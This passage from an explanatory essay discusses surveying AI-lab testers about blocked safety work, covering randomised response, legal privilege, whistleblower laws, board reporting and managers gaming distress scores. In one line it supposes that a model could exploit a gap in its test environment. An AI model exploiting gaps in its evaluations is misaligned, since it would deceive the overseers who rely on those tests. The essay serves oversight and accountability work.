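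The policies have changed since then. Anthropic was about to publish its own when Transformer wrote about it in late 2025. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had updated its policy after Anthropic took similar steps, and the headline described OpenAI's policy as going further. Deadlines and a commitment to publish statistics are the first things to look for in the new versions, because OpenAI had neither in 2025.

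Critics also object that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that people could also report to a board member or an independent third party. Those alternatives help only if staff know about them and the recipient can investigate without the legal team's permission.

### Hiding individual answers

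A promise of confidentiality is not enough if managers can work out who gave which answer. Reporting results only for groups above a minimum size helps, but staff may still distrust whoever holds the raw answers. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a solution called randomised response.

In a simple version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering whether they approved an inadequate safety test. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", whatever the truth. Anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. A manager who saw a "yes" could not tell whether it was a confession or a coin toss, but the lab could still estimate the total:

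True share = 2 × share answering "yes" − 1

Suppose 30% of 500 testers had approved an inadequate test. About 250 would get heads and answer "yes" regardless, and 75 of the other 250 would truthfully answer "yes". That makes 325 "yes" answers, or 65%, and the formula gives 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 30%.

The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with 4 for a direct question. With 20 people it is about 42 points, so the method is useless for a single team. It also gives an inspector no details to follow up. A lab could still use it once a year to check its ordinary survey. If 12% admitted to approving an inadequate test in the ordinary survey but the coin version gave an estimate of 30%, many people probably hid it in the ordinary survey. Staff should toss a real coin, because those who distrust the lab will not trust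 a coin toss run by its software.

### Summaries, lawyers and the board

An accurate summary can still mislead. In the example of the 25-person team, 20 people answered and 6 reported that something had stopped them from doing what they thought was right. An executive could truthfully write that "most respondents reported no obstacle" and leave out both those six and the five who never replied. If the executive reported only a lab-wide figure of 8%, readers would not see that the team's figure was 30%. Boeing's chief executive did something similar when he emphasised how many staff knew how to report undue pressure, not how many had felt it.

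A lab might also ask its lawyers to run the distress survey so that it can keep the answers secret. In the United States, attorney–client privilege usually lets a company refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this privilege to questionnaires that a drug company's chief lawyer had sent to managers while investigating suspected bribes.

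A claim of legal privilege is weaker for a routine survey meant to improve testing than for a legal investigation. Privilege also protects communications but not the facts behind them, so a court could still order the lab to produce its test logs. Sharing privileged material widely can destroy the protection, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the results from the managers who could give testers more time. Some lawyers might still favor privilege because it lets a company ask franker questions. A lab should run the regular survey as ordinary business and involve lawyers when an answer suggests that someone broke the law.

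Staff warnings can also reach executives and go no further. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Congress, dated 31 August, did not mention the warnings.

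If this account is right, it is the closest known case at a frontier lab to the pattern a distress survey should find. Staff raised a specific safety concern, executives overrode it under production pressure, and a related incident followed. We don't know how distressed the two employees were, or how many similar warnings came before tests that went well. The executives would have learned little from a survey, because they had already heard the concern and chosen speed. A survey might have helped the board if the board had received the results directly rather than through those executives.

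### When secrecy is justified

Some survey answers should stay secret. A comment describing a gap in a test environment could help an attacker or a model exploit it. Another might reveal an unreleased model's abilities to a competitor. Answers about distress can also be close to medical information, and a complaint may accuse a named manager who has not had a chance to respond.

These reasons apply much more to details than to totals. An attacker gains nothing useful from knowing that 80% of staff answered, and a competitor learns very little from knowing that 12% of testers reported a blocked test. These figures may embarrass the lab, but that is not a security risk. AIWI makes the same point about whistleblowing policies, which contain procedures and guarantees but no trade secrets.

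A lab could also withhold an account of a security gap until it has closed the gap, then publish a short description. Without a deadline, secrecy meant to be temporary can easily become permanent. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, propose that California set up a secure government hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for handling what it receives. Companies would have less reason to fear that trade secrets would reach competitors, and employees' reports would be more likely to lead to action. A similar office could receive survey results too sensitive to publish.

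### What the laws protect

The laws described here protect people who report certain dangers or violations. None appears to require a lab to survey its staff about distress or to publish the results.

| Law | What it protects or requires | Would it reach survey results? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act | Only if they pass on results that they reasonably believe show one of these |
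| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Requires safety frameworks, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Only indirectly, if an answer reveals an incident the lab must report |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Requires independent annual audits of large developers from 2028 | Possibly, if an auditor asks for them |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Protects people who report breaches of EU law, including many former staff and contractors | If they help show a breach, or if regulators request them while checking compliance |

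SB 53 protects disclosures by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the evaluator who wanted two more weeks, but it might not include the human resources analyst who ran the survey and saw that twenty evaluators had the same complaint. Transformer notes that the act covers fewer kinds of workers than an earlier California bill, SB 1047, and protects fewer disclosures.

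An older California law fills part of this gap. Bullock and Arnold explain that section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or within the company, and forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent such reports. The law would protect the analyst if the answers revealed a violation, but a shortened test may be legal even if it is dangerous.

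Illinois has a broader general law that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a rule. New York's general labour law has a similar provision. An average distress score of 6 out of 10 would be very unlikely to meet that standard in either state, though it might be met by twenty reports that a lab had released a model without testing its ability to attack hospitals.

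SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. The requirement doesn't cover survey answers, but a lab could include its survey results in the same quarterly papers, which would make it harder for executives to withhold them from directors.

Requiring labs to publish their distress scores could distort the surveys. Bullock and Arnold warn that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strict policies. Similarly, if a law punished high distress scores but let each lab choose its questions, labs would choose questions unlikely to reveal distress. To prevent this, legislators would have to set the questions themselves, or require only that each lab carry out a survey and show an auditor what it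 did about the answers.

### When managers are judged on the score

Targets can distort a measure even when nobody hides the data. In a 2006 study of English health care, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how a target for treating emergency patients within four hours of arrival led some hospitals to keep patients waiting in ambulances outside. That time did not count towards the four hours, so the hospitals' records looked good despite the wait.

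A manager at a lab could do something similar. Suppose the lab promises a bonus to managers whose teams keep the share reporting a blocked action below 20%:

| What the manager does | People reporting a blocked action | Bonus? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 20, or 30% | No |
| Gives three of the six the testing time they need | 3 of 20, or 15% | Yes |
| Persuades three of the six to answer that nothing stopped them | 3 of 20, or 15% | Yes |
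| Moves three of the six to another team | 3 of 17, or 18% | Yes |

The survey alone cannot show whether a manager fixed half the problem or talked people out of reporting it. Test logs can, unless the manager manipulates those too. For example, if the lab counts how often tests end early, a manager can plan one-week tests instead of three-week tests and never cut one short. An inspector should therefore also compare the planned time with the time that testing similar models needed in the past.

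A lab should not tie pay or promotion to distress scores. It could instead judge managers on whether they answer written objections and give reasons. Managers can game that measure too, by sending twenty quick refusals, so someone outside the team should read a sample of the answers.

### Do the safeguards work?

An outside custodian, such as a university, could collect the answers, keep the codes that identify people, and publish the totals. This would make it much harder for a manager to identify respondents or for an executive to rewrite the results. But formal independence is not enough. BP and Transocean both hired outside firms, and the public still learned the results only after people had died.

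The contract should therefore give the custodian the right to publish agreed totals without the lab's approval. It should also require the lab to pay in advance, so that it cannot withhold money after a bad result. The custodian will need strong security, because a collection of complaints about unreleased models would attract thieves. These measures won't help if employees are afraid to answer truthfully, or if the lab refuses to hire a custodian.

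Publishing response rates takes little effort and reveals almost nothing confidential. A sharp fall in the rate is a reason to distrust a favorable average. A high rate is less informative, because managers can pressure everyone to fill in the form, and frightened staff can all report that nothing happened. The lab should also publish how many people it invited, because otherwise it could raise the rate by leaving out contractors or anyone who had resigned.

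Fixed questions stop a lab from dropping the question that produced the worst result. But testing methods change quickly, so a question about approval forms may become useless if the lab stops using them. Managers also gradually learn which answers affect their scores. A reasonable compromise is to keep a core of questions for at least two years, add new ones after them, and publish the reason for any deletion.

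Reporting directly to the board bypasses executives who soften bad news. The custodian should give directors the full counts and spend part of the meeting with them without executives present. Directors may still want a profitable launch as much as the executives do, and they may not understand the tests well enough to ask good questions. The minutes should record the directors' decision on each serious finding so that an auditor can later check whether anyone carried it out.

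The lab should also announce the publication date before it sends the questionnaire. If that date passes without results, employees and outsiders will at least know and can ask the board why.
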